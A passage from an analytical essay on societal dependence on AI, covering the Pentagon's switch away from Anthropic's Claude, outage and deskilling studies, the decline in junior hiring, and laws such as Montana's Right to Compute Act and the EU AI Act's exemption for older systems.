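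Hegseth gave Anthropic six months to hand over its services to another provider, according to Bloomberg's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026), but he never asked the armed forces to manage without AI. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply ChatGPT for classified work, Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports. OpenAI later amended its agreement, adding what Scientific American describes as the surveillance limits that Anthropic had wanted. The Pentagon was therefore still subject to a supplier's conditions after changing suppliers.

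### Resistance inside the Pentagon

In March, staff and contractors told Reuters they did not want to give up Claude. One contractor said the Pentagon's permanent IT staff hated the decision because they "had finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". Developers stood to lose the agents they had built to sift through data. Some staff were slow to replace Claude because they were still building new workflows with it.

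Others delayed because they expected the order to be reversed. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to another company or to leave in a way that would let them return quickly. Such caution was sensible for each of them, but it slowed the withdrawal. Users who think a ban may not last have good reason to put off spending money on an alternative.

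The Pentagon also ordered contractors to assess and report how much they relied on Anthropic, which suggests that it did not already know. Later in the month, its chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the Pentagon would need more than a month just to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

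Some people went back to working without AI. An official told Reuters that staff were now using tools such as Microsoft Excel to do by hand some of the searches that Claude had done. The official called the change wasteful, but it shows that the staff still knew how to do this work. They had used Claude for less than a year. An organisation that had relied on it for ten years, and had hired people who had never done the searches themselves, might not have been able to go back to doing them by hand.

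### Seven months to change suppliers

Joe Saunders, who runs the defence contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. The Pentagon moved faster. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of research, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that all the Maven work had moved "months ago".

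The courts left the outcome uncertain almost to the end. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin permanently blocked the measures against Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The Pentagon had also blacklisted the company under a second law, and a federal appeals court upheld that decision in September, according to Reuters (*US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

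On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. The Spanish version, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), says the department had used Claude to analyse intelligence data through Maven and has had to move to other models. The BBC's sources, who included former military personnel and contractors, said the military had still been actively using Claude to analyse data the week before, according to hronika.info's *Anthropic в чёрном списке, однако всё ещё на посту* (2026).

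That is hard to reconcile with Michael's claim about Maven. He had an interest in making the move look easy, while contractors may have known only about the part of the system they worked on. It is also possible that Maven had switched to other models for most purposes while some users kept working with Claude.

The Pentagon missed its own deadline by more than a month. *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (Qué!, 2026) says nobody explained the delay, but *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes it to the number of systems that contained Claude. Even so, the whole process took about seven months, roughly half as long as Saunders had predicted. He probably assumed an ordinary certification process, whereas the defence secretary wanted this one finished quickly and several rival companies were eager to take over the work.

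It is less clear how much the military lost by switching. Michael said that people working with Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that xAI's model, Grok, was far faster than both. In March a contractor had told Reuters that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. In September another official told Vincent that work he could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. But the official blamed this mainly on missing features, such as the ability to build agents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves.

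Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, whichever company made it. His remedy was to use several, so that the Pentagon could change again if one fell behind. This should make the next change of supplier easier, but it does nothing to preserve the ability to work without a model. As the Pentagon reduced its dependence on Anthropic, it was coming to depend more on AI overall and encouraging its staff to use it more. One official told Vincent that staff could not bring in a piece of work unless they had run it through AI at least once.

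### What happens when a model disappears for a few days

Another government order allowed a more precise measurement of the burden of switching. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers from Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Access returned on 1 July. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had started using the model and compared them with 8,908 who had used an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, throughout.

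Before the suspension, 82 per cent of the code changes that these programmers proposed with Claude's help listed Fable 5 as the model. During the suspension, under 1 per cent did, and about three-quarters listed Opus 4.8. The programmers proposed 5.0 changes a day, slightly more than the 4.8 before Fable 5 came out. The share of changes that entered a project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the margin of error ran from −1.4 to 4.3, so the true effect could be zero. When Fable 5 returned, only 27 per cent of the changes listed it.

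By Hua's measure, therefore, these programmers lost very little by switching. But three days is too short to build much around a new model, and Opus 4.8 came from the same company and worked in the same tool. The measure is also crude. In a sample of 2,019 changes, programmers had approved 95 per cent of their own work, so code entering a project shows only that its author thought it was good enough.

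Service outages are shorter but happen much more often. SMU, a university in Singapore, describes a study of eight ChatGPT outages during American stock market hours in 2023. The outages lasted about two hours on average, and trading volume fell significantly across the eight combined. Xiaoxue He, in *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, found that trading by small investors fell by 5.6 per cent during ChatGPT outages. Other chatbots existed, but investors who expected ChatGPT back soon had little reason to look for one.

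Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, compiled a list of 5,868 outages at 30 AI providers in 2025 and 2026 and compared it with activity on Ethereum, a public blockchain where automated programs trade for profit. The blockchain records when traders publish a new program and when their existing programs make a trade. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of traders publishing a new program fell to 67% of its usual level. It was still at 66% two days later and rebounded on the third day. Programs already in use kept trading as normal.

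The two results differ because traders use AI to write the programs, not to run them. A language model takes seconds to reply, which is too slow for a trading program that has to act within milliseconds. A country that withdrew AI would likewise keep the software AI had helped write, at least until someone needed to change it.

Wu cannot tell which traders used AI or whether they switched to another provider. The number of contracts that traders published for other purposes did not fall during outages. A general slowdown on Ethereum is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the result is slightly puzzling if traders use AI for all their code. Still, the rebound suggests that many traders chose to wait for AI rather than write the code themselves.

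Wu cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues on customer-support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months. When the assistant failed, instead of waiting for it to return, they kept working at the faster pace they had reached with it, apparently because they had learned from it. Whether people learn from AI or lose skills to it probably depends on how they use it.

### Four days without any language model

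People in these studies had usually lost one model but could use another. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, instead asked ten heavy users in South Korea, six of them students, to avoid all language models for four working days. The participants recorded each moment when they wanted to use a model, at least five times a day.

All ten participants got through the four days, but several did so by lowering their standards or putting work off. One sent a professor emails in imperfect English. An English teacher changed her schedule or worked overtime because finding materials took so long. Participants felt they were burdening other people by asking for help, though two found it more useful than asking a model. Some also said they understood their work better and felt it was more their own.

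One student said she would not have joined if she had had a programming assignment that week, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. Oh and colleagues could have missed some of the worst disruption, since people with urgent work they could not do alone had a reason not to join. Participants could also have postponed difficult tasks, since the withdrawal lasted only four days. In a permanent withdrawal, people could not postpone their work until the model came back, but they would have time to learn other methods and their employers could hire more staff. The study cannot show which effect would be larger.

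Larger experiments of this kind are becoming difficult to run. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (2026) rejects taking Copilot away from a random group of engineers, because it would disrupt their work and drive them to another tool. It adds that such a trial would measure the harm of losing the tool rather than the benefit of having it. That is a good reason for an employer not to run the trial, but anyone considering a withdrawal would need to know how much harm it would do.

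Suppose an office completes 100 reports a week with one company's model, 95 with a rival's and 60 with no AI. Switching to the rival would lower its output by five reports a week, while giving up AI would lower it by 40. Over the next few years, the employees who can write a report unaided leave, and output without AI falls to 20. Giving up AI would now lower output by 80 reports a week, though switching would still lower it by only five. The office could switch models every year without any trouble and never notice that giving up AI had become harder.

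## Skills and jobs handed over to AI

In the office example, giving up AI became more expensive because the employees who could write a report unaided had left. An occupation can lose the ability to work without AI in three ways. Experienced people may get worse at skills they no longer practise. Learners may never acquire a skill because AI does their exercises. Employers may stop hiring and training beginners, leaving nobody to replace experts who retire. A rusty expert can practise again and a student can take another course, but an occupation that has stopped training people may run out of teachers.

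Kim, Lee and colleagues argue in *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared* that deskilling is already making individuals and whole countries dependent on AI. They develop the argument through scenarios, but the experimental evidence is more mixed.

### Experienced doctors

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one is a standard measure of quality and an unusually clear measure of the doctor's skill. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

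Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. It switched on or off automatically by date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI, 795 from the three months before the software arrived and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years' experience. Their detection rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

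Other changes may also have affected the results. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did nearly twice as many examinations in the second period as in the first. The doctors may have been more hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

The examinations with AI make the second explanation, that the new patients had fewer adenomas, more plausible. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, below the 28.4 per cent they had managed before they had any AI. If the new patients had fewer adenomas, detection rates would have fallen both with and without AI, as they did. However, Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline after adjusting for patients' age and sex. They suggest that AI may look helpful in trials partly because doctors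 have got worse without it. The doctors also found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, so they were probably missing mainly the less dangerous growths.

A Norwegian trial came closer to testing a withdrawal. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

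| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Once the AI was gone, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. The margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, but not one as steep as in Poland.

Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Any loss of skill may therefore be temporary, in which case a hospital that gave up AI would have worse results only for a while.

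These doctors had used AI for only months. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' detection without AI did not decline. But the doctors gained experience over those years, which could have hidden a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

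### Learning with a chatbot

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on nearly 1,000 high-school mathematics students in Turkey. One version worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and the other gave hints designed by teachers instead of solutions.

Students with the ordinary version did 48 per cent better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. Students who got hints did 127 per cent better in practice and about the same as the students without AI in the exam. Hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, but a school that looked only at practice scores would have judged both versions successful.

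Working programmers can also learn less when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 of them two tasks that required an unfamiliar code library, a collection of ready-made functions. Half could use an AI assistant. That half did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz that everyone then took without AI. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them.

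The four programmers who had AI write all their code averaged 39 per cent in the quiz. The seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent and took about two and a half minutes longer over the tasks. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be larger with AI agents, which need fewer instructions and so give the user less reason to think about the problem.

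Even a few minutes of AI help can leave people doing worse once it is taken away. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people, in which some participants used a chatbot and then lost it without warning. In the better designed of the two trials on fractions, people who had used AI then solved 71 per cent of the problems, compared with 77 per cent for those who had worked alone throughout. AI users who had mostly asked for answers solved 65 per cent. Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget fractions, so the AI users had probably just missed some practice or become less willing to make an effort.

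*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), however, found that access to AI helped students learn. The researchers gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others on a test without it straight afterwards, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of them had used AI to explain things. The gains faded among the few who had it write the essay for them.

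The fixed study time may account for much of the difference. Both groups spent about the same time on the work, so students who saved time on writing could spend it on reading. At home, they could stop early instead. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) used records from an online mathematics platform and found that after ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on problems AI could easily solve. They later did worse on such problems in supervised tests but better in unsupervised ones, probably because they were using AI in the latter. A general decline in schooling would have lowered both sets of scores.

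AI can also teach well when the learner does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while AI commented on their attempts, and improved considerably. Contractor and Reyes report that Autor and colleagues found an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more from a draft because they can already tell which parts are good.

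Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is reducing skills across a whole population. AI companies have records of millions of conversations but do not know what users can do unaided, while the experiments that test this have had at most about 1,000 participants. The experiments do show that a chatbot designed to give hints can do much less harm than one that gives answers. But students with a deadline and many employers will often prefer the one that gives answers.

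### Hiring and training beginners

Beginners have traditionally done routine work that offsets part of the cost of training them. Suppose a law firm pays a trainee $70,000 a year. The trainee does routine work worth $50,000, and the firm expects to gain another $30,000 from having a more skilled lawyer later, so hiring the trainee leaves it $10,000 better off. If AI can do the same routine work for $5,000, the trainee's work is worth only $5,000 to the firm, and hiring them would leave it $35,000 worse off.

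The firm could offer a much lower salary, but few graduates could afford to accept it. It could also hope to hire experienced lawyers that other firms have trained. If every firm does this, the supply of experienced lawyers will eventually run out. As with the streetcars, the alternative disappears even though each decision is reasonable.

Employers may have begun to hire fewer beginners. Fan cites two studies that found a decline in junior hiring at companies that adopted AI. The first version of Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's study, from August 2025, used American payroll records to estimate that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed jobs. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that companies were mostly hiring fewer juniors rather than dismissing the ones they had.

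AI is not the only possible cause. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and many technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Employers who need to save money often cut entry-level hiring first. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared different jobs within the same company, which rules out problems that affect all its staff equally. But a company that had hired too many programmers would cut back on programmers in particular, and because their work is among the most exposed to AI, the cutback could look like an effect of AI.

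Enrolment in US undergraduate and graduate computing programmes has also fallen recently. Because the undergraduate total covers about four year groups, the newest group must have shrunk by a larger percentage than the total, unless many existing students changed subject.

Students may be avoiding computing because they have read that AI is taking the jobs, even if interest rates did more to reduce them. Some of the fall in enrolment may also be a correction, since computing had been one of the fastest-growing subjects. Graduate programmes rely heavily on foreign students, whose decisions also depend on visa rules. And if AI writes most code, a country may need fewer programmers. But fewer computing students now will still mean fewer experienced programmers in the 2030s, whatever caused the fall.

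### When fewer people can check the work

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes programmers' work as moving from writing code towards specifying what a program should do and checking what AI agents produce. Checking requires the ability to find errors, the skill in which Shen and Tamkin's AI users had fallen furthest behind.

Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, builds this problem into Arthur's model of lock-in. Hila gives the value of delegating work to AI as:

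U = P(n) / C + r × n

Here n is the number of people who already delegate, P is the quality of the results and C is the effort it takes to get them. In the last term, which comes from Arthur, each earlier adopter adds r to the value, for instance because colleagues share the same tools and expect work at the same speed. Arthur treated the rest of the value as fixed. In Hila's version, quality falls as more people delegate, because undetected errors spread and people get worse at spotting them.

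Suppose careful users check everything, which gives a quality of 90 for an effort of 10, so careful use is worth 9 to the first user. Delegating gives a quality of 60 for an effort of 5, so it is worth 12. Each person who delegates lowers the quality of delegated work by 0.2, and r is 0.1 for both ways of working.

| Number of earlier adopters | 0 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of delegated work | 60 | 50 | 40 |
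| Quality divided by effort | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Gain from earlier adopters | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Total value of delegating | 12 | 15 | 18 |
| Value of careful use, if as many people had chosen it | 9 | 14 | 19 |

The first user delegates because delegating is worth 12 and careful use is worth 9, and every later user does the same. Each new adopter adds 0.1 to the value of delegating, while the fall in quality subtracts only 0.04, so nobody wants to stop even though quality drops by a third. After 100 adoptions, delegating is worth 18, but careful use would have been worth 19 if everyone had chosen it.

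The equation leaves out part of the problem Hila describes. If people lose the ability to check, careful use should also become harder. If it takes twice the effort, someone who stops delegating on their own gets a value of 4.5 instead of 9. This version is closer to car dependence than Arthur's original model is, because the alternative gets worse while people are not using it.

Hila offers no data, and the paper is inconsistent about when quality starts to fall. Under the condition printed with the equation, quality falls from the first adopter, but according to the text it may rise at first and fall only after a threshold. The model also leaves out improvements in AI, which could raise the quality of delegated work faster than fading human skills lower it. People would then have good reason to keep delegating, but they would still find it harder to stop.

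### How long a lost profession takes to rebuild

Companies can sometimes quickly reverse a decision to replace people with AI. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, though AI continued to handle most enquiries. New agents need only weeks of training, and many experienced ones were still working for other companies. Rehiring would have been harder if those companies had all stopped employing agents too.

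Doctors who have lost some of their skill could probably recover it fairly soon, much as pilots keep theirs by sometimes flying by hand. Pedersen and colleagues cite research finding that trainees needed about 325 colonoscopies to detect adenomas adequately in men and 539 in women. At ten a week, that would take one to two years.

Replacing the doctors themselves would take much longer. In the United States, a specialist in digestive diseases trains for about ten years after college. Suppose a country has 1,000 such specialists, spread evenly over 30-year careers, so that about 33 retire each year. It closes its training programme because AI does most of their work. Fifteen years later it reopens the programme and admits twice as many trainees a year as before.

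| Years since training stopped | What happens | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The programme closes | 1,000 |
| 15 | The programme reopens | 500 |
| 25 | The first new specialists qualify | 167 |
| 30 | The last of the old specialists retire | 333 |
| 40 | Numbers are back to normal | 1,000 |

The country needs 25 years to recover from a 15-year gap, and the shortage gets worse for the first ten. If it could train only as many people a year as before, recovery would take 40 years. With a four-year course, such as a computing degree, recovery would take 19 years instead of 25. The difference is small because most of the time is spent refilling a profession that normally takes in only a few people each year.

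Even 25 years is optimistic, because there would be few specialists to teach the trainees. Before the closure there was one trainee for every three specialists, but just before the first new specialists qualify there would be four trainees for every specialist. AI tutors might help with the teaching, and the country could try to recruit specialists from abroad, provided other countries had kept training them.

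## Laws written around AI

A law can keep people in an occupation from forgetting how to work without AI by requiring some of them to stay in practice. In 2025 Montana's legislature considered such a rule for critical infrastructure, but removed it before passing the bill. The bill became the Right to Compute Act, which makes it harder for state and local governments in Montana to restrict computing.

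The Act is closer to the 1925 Los Angeles ordinance, after which people who wanted to take space from drivers had to justify it, than to parking minimums, which required builders to provide for cars. It does not require anyone to use AI. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that writes model bills for state lawmakers, promotes similar laws elsewhere. ALEC Action's *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute* describes the purpose of such a law as shifting the burden of justification from citizens to government.

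### What Montana's legislature took out

Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) allows governments to restrict the lawful use of privately owned computing only if the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling public interest. American courts apply a similar test to many laws that restrict speech, and those laws often fail it. The Act covers hardware, software, algorithms and analog tools.

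The first version of the bill, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), had the same core but differed in four important ways:

| Subject | First version | Enacted version |
|---|---|---|
| AI that controls critical infrastructure | The operator must be able to switch it off and return to human control | The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy |
| Working without AI | The operator must test a fallback and review the plan every year | No requirement |
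| Reasons for restricting computing | A compelling interest in public health or safety | Any compelling interest |
| Government actions the law limits | Fees, permits, tests and other rules | The same list without fees |

An operator can now meet the infrastructure duty by writing a risk policy, which isn't required until after the AI is running. The Act also exempts many chatbots from this duty. A company could comply and still have no staff able to run its plant by hand. Barkley and Chinault defend such laws in *Right to Compute Explained*, arguing that they pair freedom to compute with safeguards, often including human oversight. They give Montana as an example, but its law requires a risk policy and not human oversight.

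The other two changes left governments more options. A city might still be able to charge for computing that it could not ban, much as Stockholm charged for driving. A second model bill, which ALEC adopted in July 2025, could limit such charges because it would stop states from using taxes to put AI at an unfair disadvantage. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025) sets out the text.

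### Counties that do not know their powers

When a company proposed a 5,000-acre data centre in Yellowstone County, more than 7,000 people signed a petition to require that two-thirds of the county's voters approve any such project. The commissioners were unsure whether the Right to Compute Act let them regulate it. "We don't know what we have the power to do," said their chair, Mark Morse (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). Uncertainty alone can deter a county from regulating, since defending a lawsuit costs money even if the county wins.

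A recent court ruling was another obstacle. News From The States reports that the county's lawyers doubted the petition because Montana's Supreme Court had struck down a citizens' initiative on wind farms, ruling that the initiative went beyond a county's zoning powers. That ruling would still stand if the legislature repealed the Act.

A case in Missoula may clarify the Act's limits. In October 2026 the city council broadened its definition of a data centre to stop data centres from expanding within the city (Weiss, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations*). A local company, CubCloud AI, sued on 4 November. Its lawyers argue that a blanket restriction is not narrowly tailored to problems such as noise and pollution (Fairbanks, 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). If the court agrees, cities may have to set a limit for each nuisance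 instead of refusing all data centres.

Critics quoted in Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* warn that these laws could mainly benefit large corporations. CubCloud's lawsuit suggests smaller firms also have a stake. That could make the Act harder to repeal, because legislators tend to listen to businesses in their districts.

Formally, though, the Act is an ordinary statute that the legislature could repeal when it meets in early 2027. Nearly three-quarters of Montana's registered voters oppose new data centres in or near their communities, according to *New data centers face opposition from registered voters in Montana* (Juhlin, 2026). The Flathead Beacon reports that one county commissioner told residents to expect AI companies to lobby the legislature too.

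Repealing the Act might not be enough if the courts accept the legislature's claim that the right to compute is already part of the property and free-expression rights in Montana's constitution. Judges decide what the constitution means, so they can ignore this claim. But if the state's Supreme Court adopted it, opponents would have to amend the constitution or persuade the court to change its mind.

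### Few states have followed

ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*, a model bill for other states, copies most of Montana's wording but leaves out the duty to write a risk policy. ALEC also tells states to place the law among their rules on regulatory takings, which determine when a government must pay owners for restricting the use of their property.

So far the model has had little success. In April 2026 Montana was the only state with such a law. New Hampshire's House passed a version by voice vote in March and killed several proposed safeguards for AI and data centres the same week, according to Business NH Magazine's *‘Right to compute’ bill passes House while proposed data center precautions flop*. The state's Senate then sent the bill for further study, and it did not become law. The House had already rejected a constitutional amendment on the same subject. An Idaho bill failed in committee.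 Ohio's *House Bill 392* had cleared its committee by August but had not reached a full House vote.

State legislators have also become less eager to attract data centres. In *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*, Bernard (2026) found that about 11 per cent of recent data-centre bills created or increased incentives, compared with 32 per cent of an earlier set.

### When a developer demands compensation

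A company that has already committed itself under the old rules may be able to claim a vested right, meaning that the government cannot change those rules without paying. Hill County, Texas, faced such a claim after it paused data centre construction. K&L Gates' *Machines Fight Back* (2026) describes a federal lawsuit that sought $100 million, partly on the ground that the pause took the developer's property. The county soon replaced the pause with an approval process.

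The lawyers at K&L Gates thought the developer's best argument was probably that Texas counties have no power to impose such a pause. The county's retreat is therefore weak evidence about whether courts would have awarded compensation.

If courts did award compensation for lost plans, stopping a project would be expensive even before construction, the stage at which most freeway revolts succeeded. Suppose a data centre would earn its owner $150 million over its life but do $200 million of harm to its neighbours. Stopping it would leave society $50 million better off, but a county that had to compensate the owner in full would first need to raise $150 million, probably by taxing those same neighbours.

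### Washington against the states

In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considered too burdensome. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) explains that, under the order, the federal government may withhold some broadband money from states to discourage such laws. State legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills that year.

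The 1934 penalty on states that diverted motor taxes worked the same way, but Congress enacted it. An executive order cannot repeal a state's law, and a later president can cancel the order with a signature. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A federal statute that overrode the states would be much harder to undo, because no state could act until Congress changed it.

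Lobbyists have already used the prospect of the federal government overriding local zoning to argue for data centre approval. Former senator Kyrsten Sinema founded the AI Infrastructure Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft and Meta. She told officials in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, that the federal government would eventually bypass local zoning, so the city should approve a $2.5 billion data centre while it could still set terms. Chandler rejected the project anyway, according to Deseret News' *Tucson fights back against data center proposal* (2026).

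The federal government can also protect an AI company without changing any law. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over the gas turbines that power its Colossus data centre, using a Clean Air Act provision that lets citizens sue over pollution when federal officials do not. The Justice Department asked to join the case on the NAACP's side, then asked the court to dismiss it (Arnold & Porter, *Fast-Tracked but Not Frictionless*, 2026). If courts accept this, residents will be able to enforce their right to clean air only when the Justice Department lets them. A later administration could take a different view, but by then the turbines may have run for years.

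### Europe's exemption for older systems

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 protects some AI systems because they are already in use. Its main duties apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Under Article 111, a system that is on the market before those duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption does not cover practices that the Act bans, and systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

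The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. Amendments that year moved the date to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety rules. Companies therefore have longer to release systems that will be exempt because they predate the duties.

Suppose two companies sell identical recruitment software, one starting in November 2027 and the other in January 2028. Only the second has to meet the new duties. The first has a reason not to redesign its product, even to make it fairer, because a significant change would end its exemption. It also benefits from strict rules that bind only its newer rivals, so it may oppose loosening them.

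Old houses can stay exempt from new zoning rules for a century. Few employers will still want 2027 recruitment software in 2040, so this exemption will probably fade much sooner. It will last longest where a system is embedded in other software and nobody wants to change it.

### What repeal would take

| Rule | Legal form | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| The December 2025 order | Executive order | A president's signature |
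| Montana's Right to Compute Act | State statute | A vote of the legislature and the governor's signature |
| Article 111 | EU regulation | Agreement between the European Parliament and enough national governments |
| New Hampshire's rejected amendment, had it passed | State constitution | Three-fifths of each chamber and two-thirds of voters |
| A developer's right to compensation | Constitutional property right | Payment, or a change in how courts read the constitution |

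Treaties can be even harder to change, because every country involved has to agree. The trade agreement between the United States, Canada and Mexico that took effect in 2020 generally barred governments from demanding a foreign program's source code as a condition of its sale. It made an exception for specific investigations, so it would restrict routine inspection of AI more than inquiries into a particular harm.

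Neither the executive order nor Montana's Act is formally difficult to repeal, but investment could make repeal harder in practice, as with the Los Angeles ordinance. A company that builds a data centre in Montana because of the Right to Compute Act will have far more to lose from repeal than it would have had in 2025.

### Campaign money without motoring clubs

AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. The publication Transformer judged in November that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly in the midterms and pro-safety groups had done well.

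Car businesses did better in the 1923 Cincinnati vote on speed governors, partly because the ordinance would have slowed thousands of drivers' own cars. Motoring clubs kept these drivers organised between votes. AI has many users, but hardly any belong to a similar club. The users who protested when OpenAI removed GPT-4o wanted that model back and had no wider aims. The AI industry relies more on groups such as ALEC, which can draft bills but cannot mobilise many voters.

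In Montana, the opponents have collected signatures. This is a limited advantage, since the Cincinnati petitioners also had plenty of signatures and still lost. Someone who opposes a nearby data centre may use a chatbot every day, so a proposal to restrict the chatbot could be much less popular than the Montana poll suggests.

### The Red Flag Acts

Lawmakers can also do harm by restricting a technology too early. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026, Washington University Law Review) presents Britain's Red Flag Acts as a warning for AI. In 1865 Parliament required someone carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of any self-propelled road vehicle. It also set speed limits of four miles per hour in the country and two in towns. Politicians worried about steam engines of up to 14 tons on narrow lanes, and carriage operators and railway companies lobbied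 for strict limits. By the 1890s, engineers were building cars that weighed about a ton, but the law still treated them like the old steam engines.

Parliament lifted the restrictions in 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles per hour. Many writers blame the restrictions for Britain losing its early lead in cars to France, Germany and the United States, though Lindsey says in a footnote that he does not try to prove this. The first cars with internal combustion engines appeared in the 1880s, so the law could have held them back for little more than ten of its 31 years.

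Lindsey's own examples also include rules that were too weak. Congress needed three laws, in 1838, 1852 and 1871, to regulate steamboats properly. California's AI safety bill SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Lindsey cites a forecast that this much computing would cost $155 million in 2024 but only $31 million by 2029. The bill let officials adjust the computing threshold but not lower the cost threshold, so powerful models would have become exempt as they got cheaper to train.

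Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* draws the opposite lesson from plastics. Scientists noticed plastic debris in the Sargasso Sea in 1972, but Congress did not order a national strategy against plastic pollution until 2020, and the strategy is not binding. By 2020, plastic was in too many products to remove easily.

Both kinds of mistake are harmful, but the Red Flag Acts were easier to correct. One new law was enough, because hardly anyone had built a home or a business that depended on cars going slowly. The Acts may have permanently set back British manufacturers, but they did no lasting harm to British drivers.

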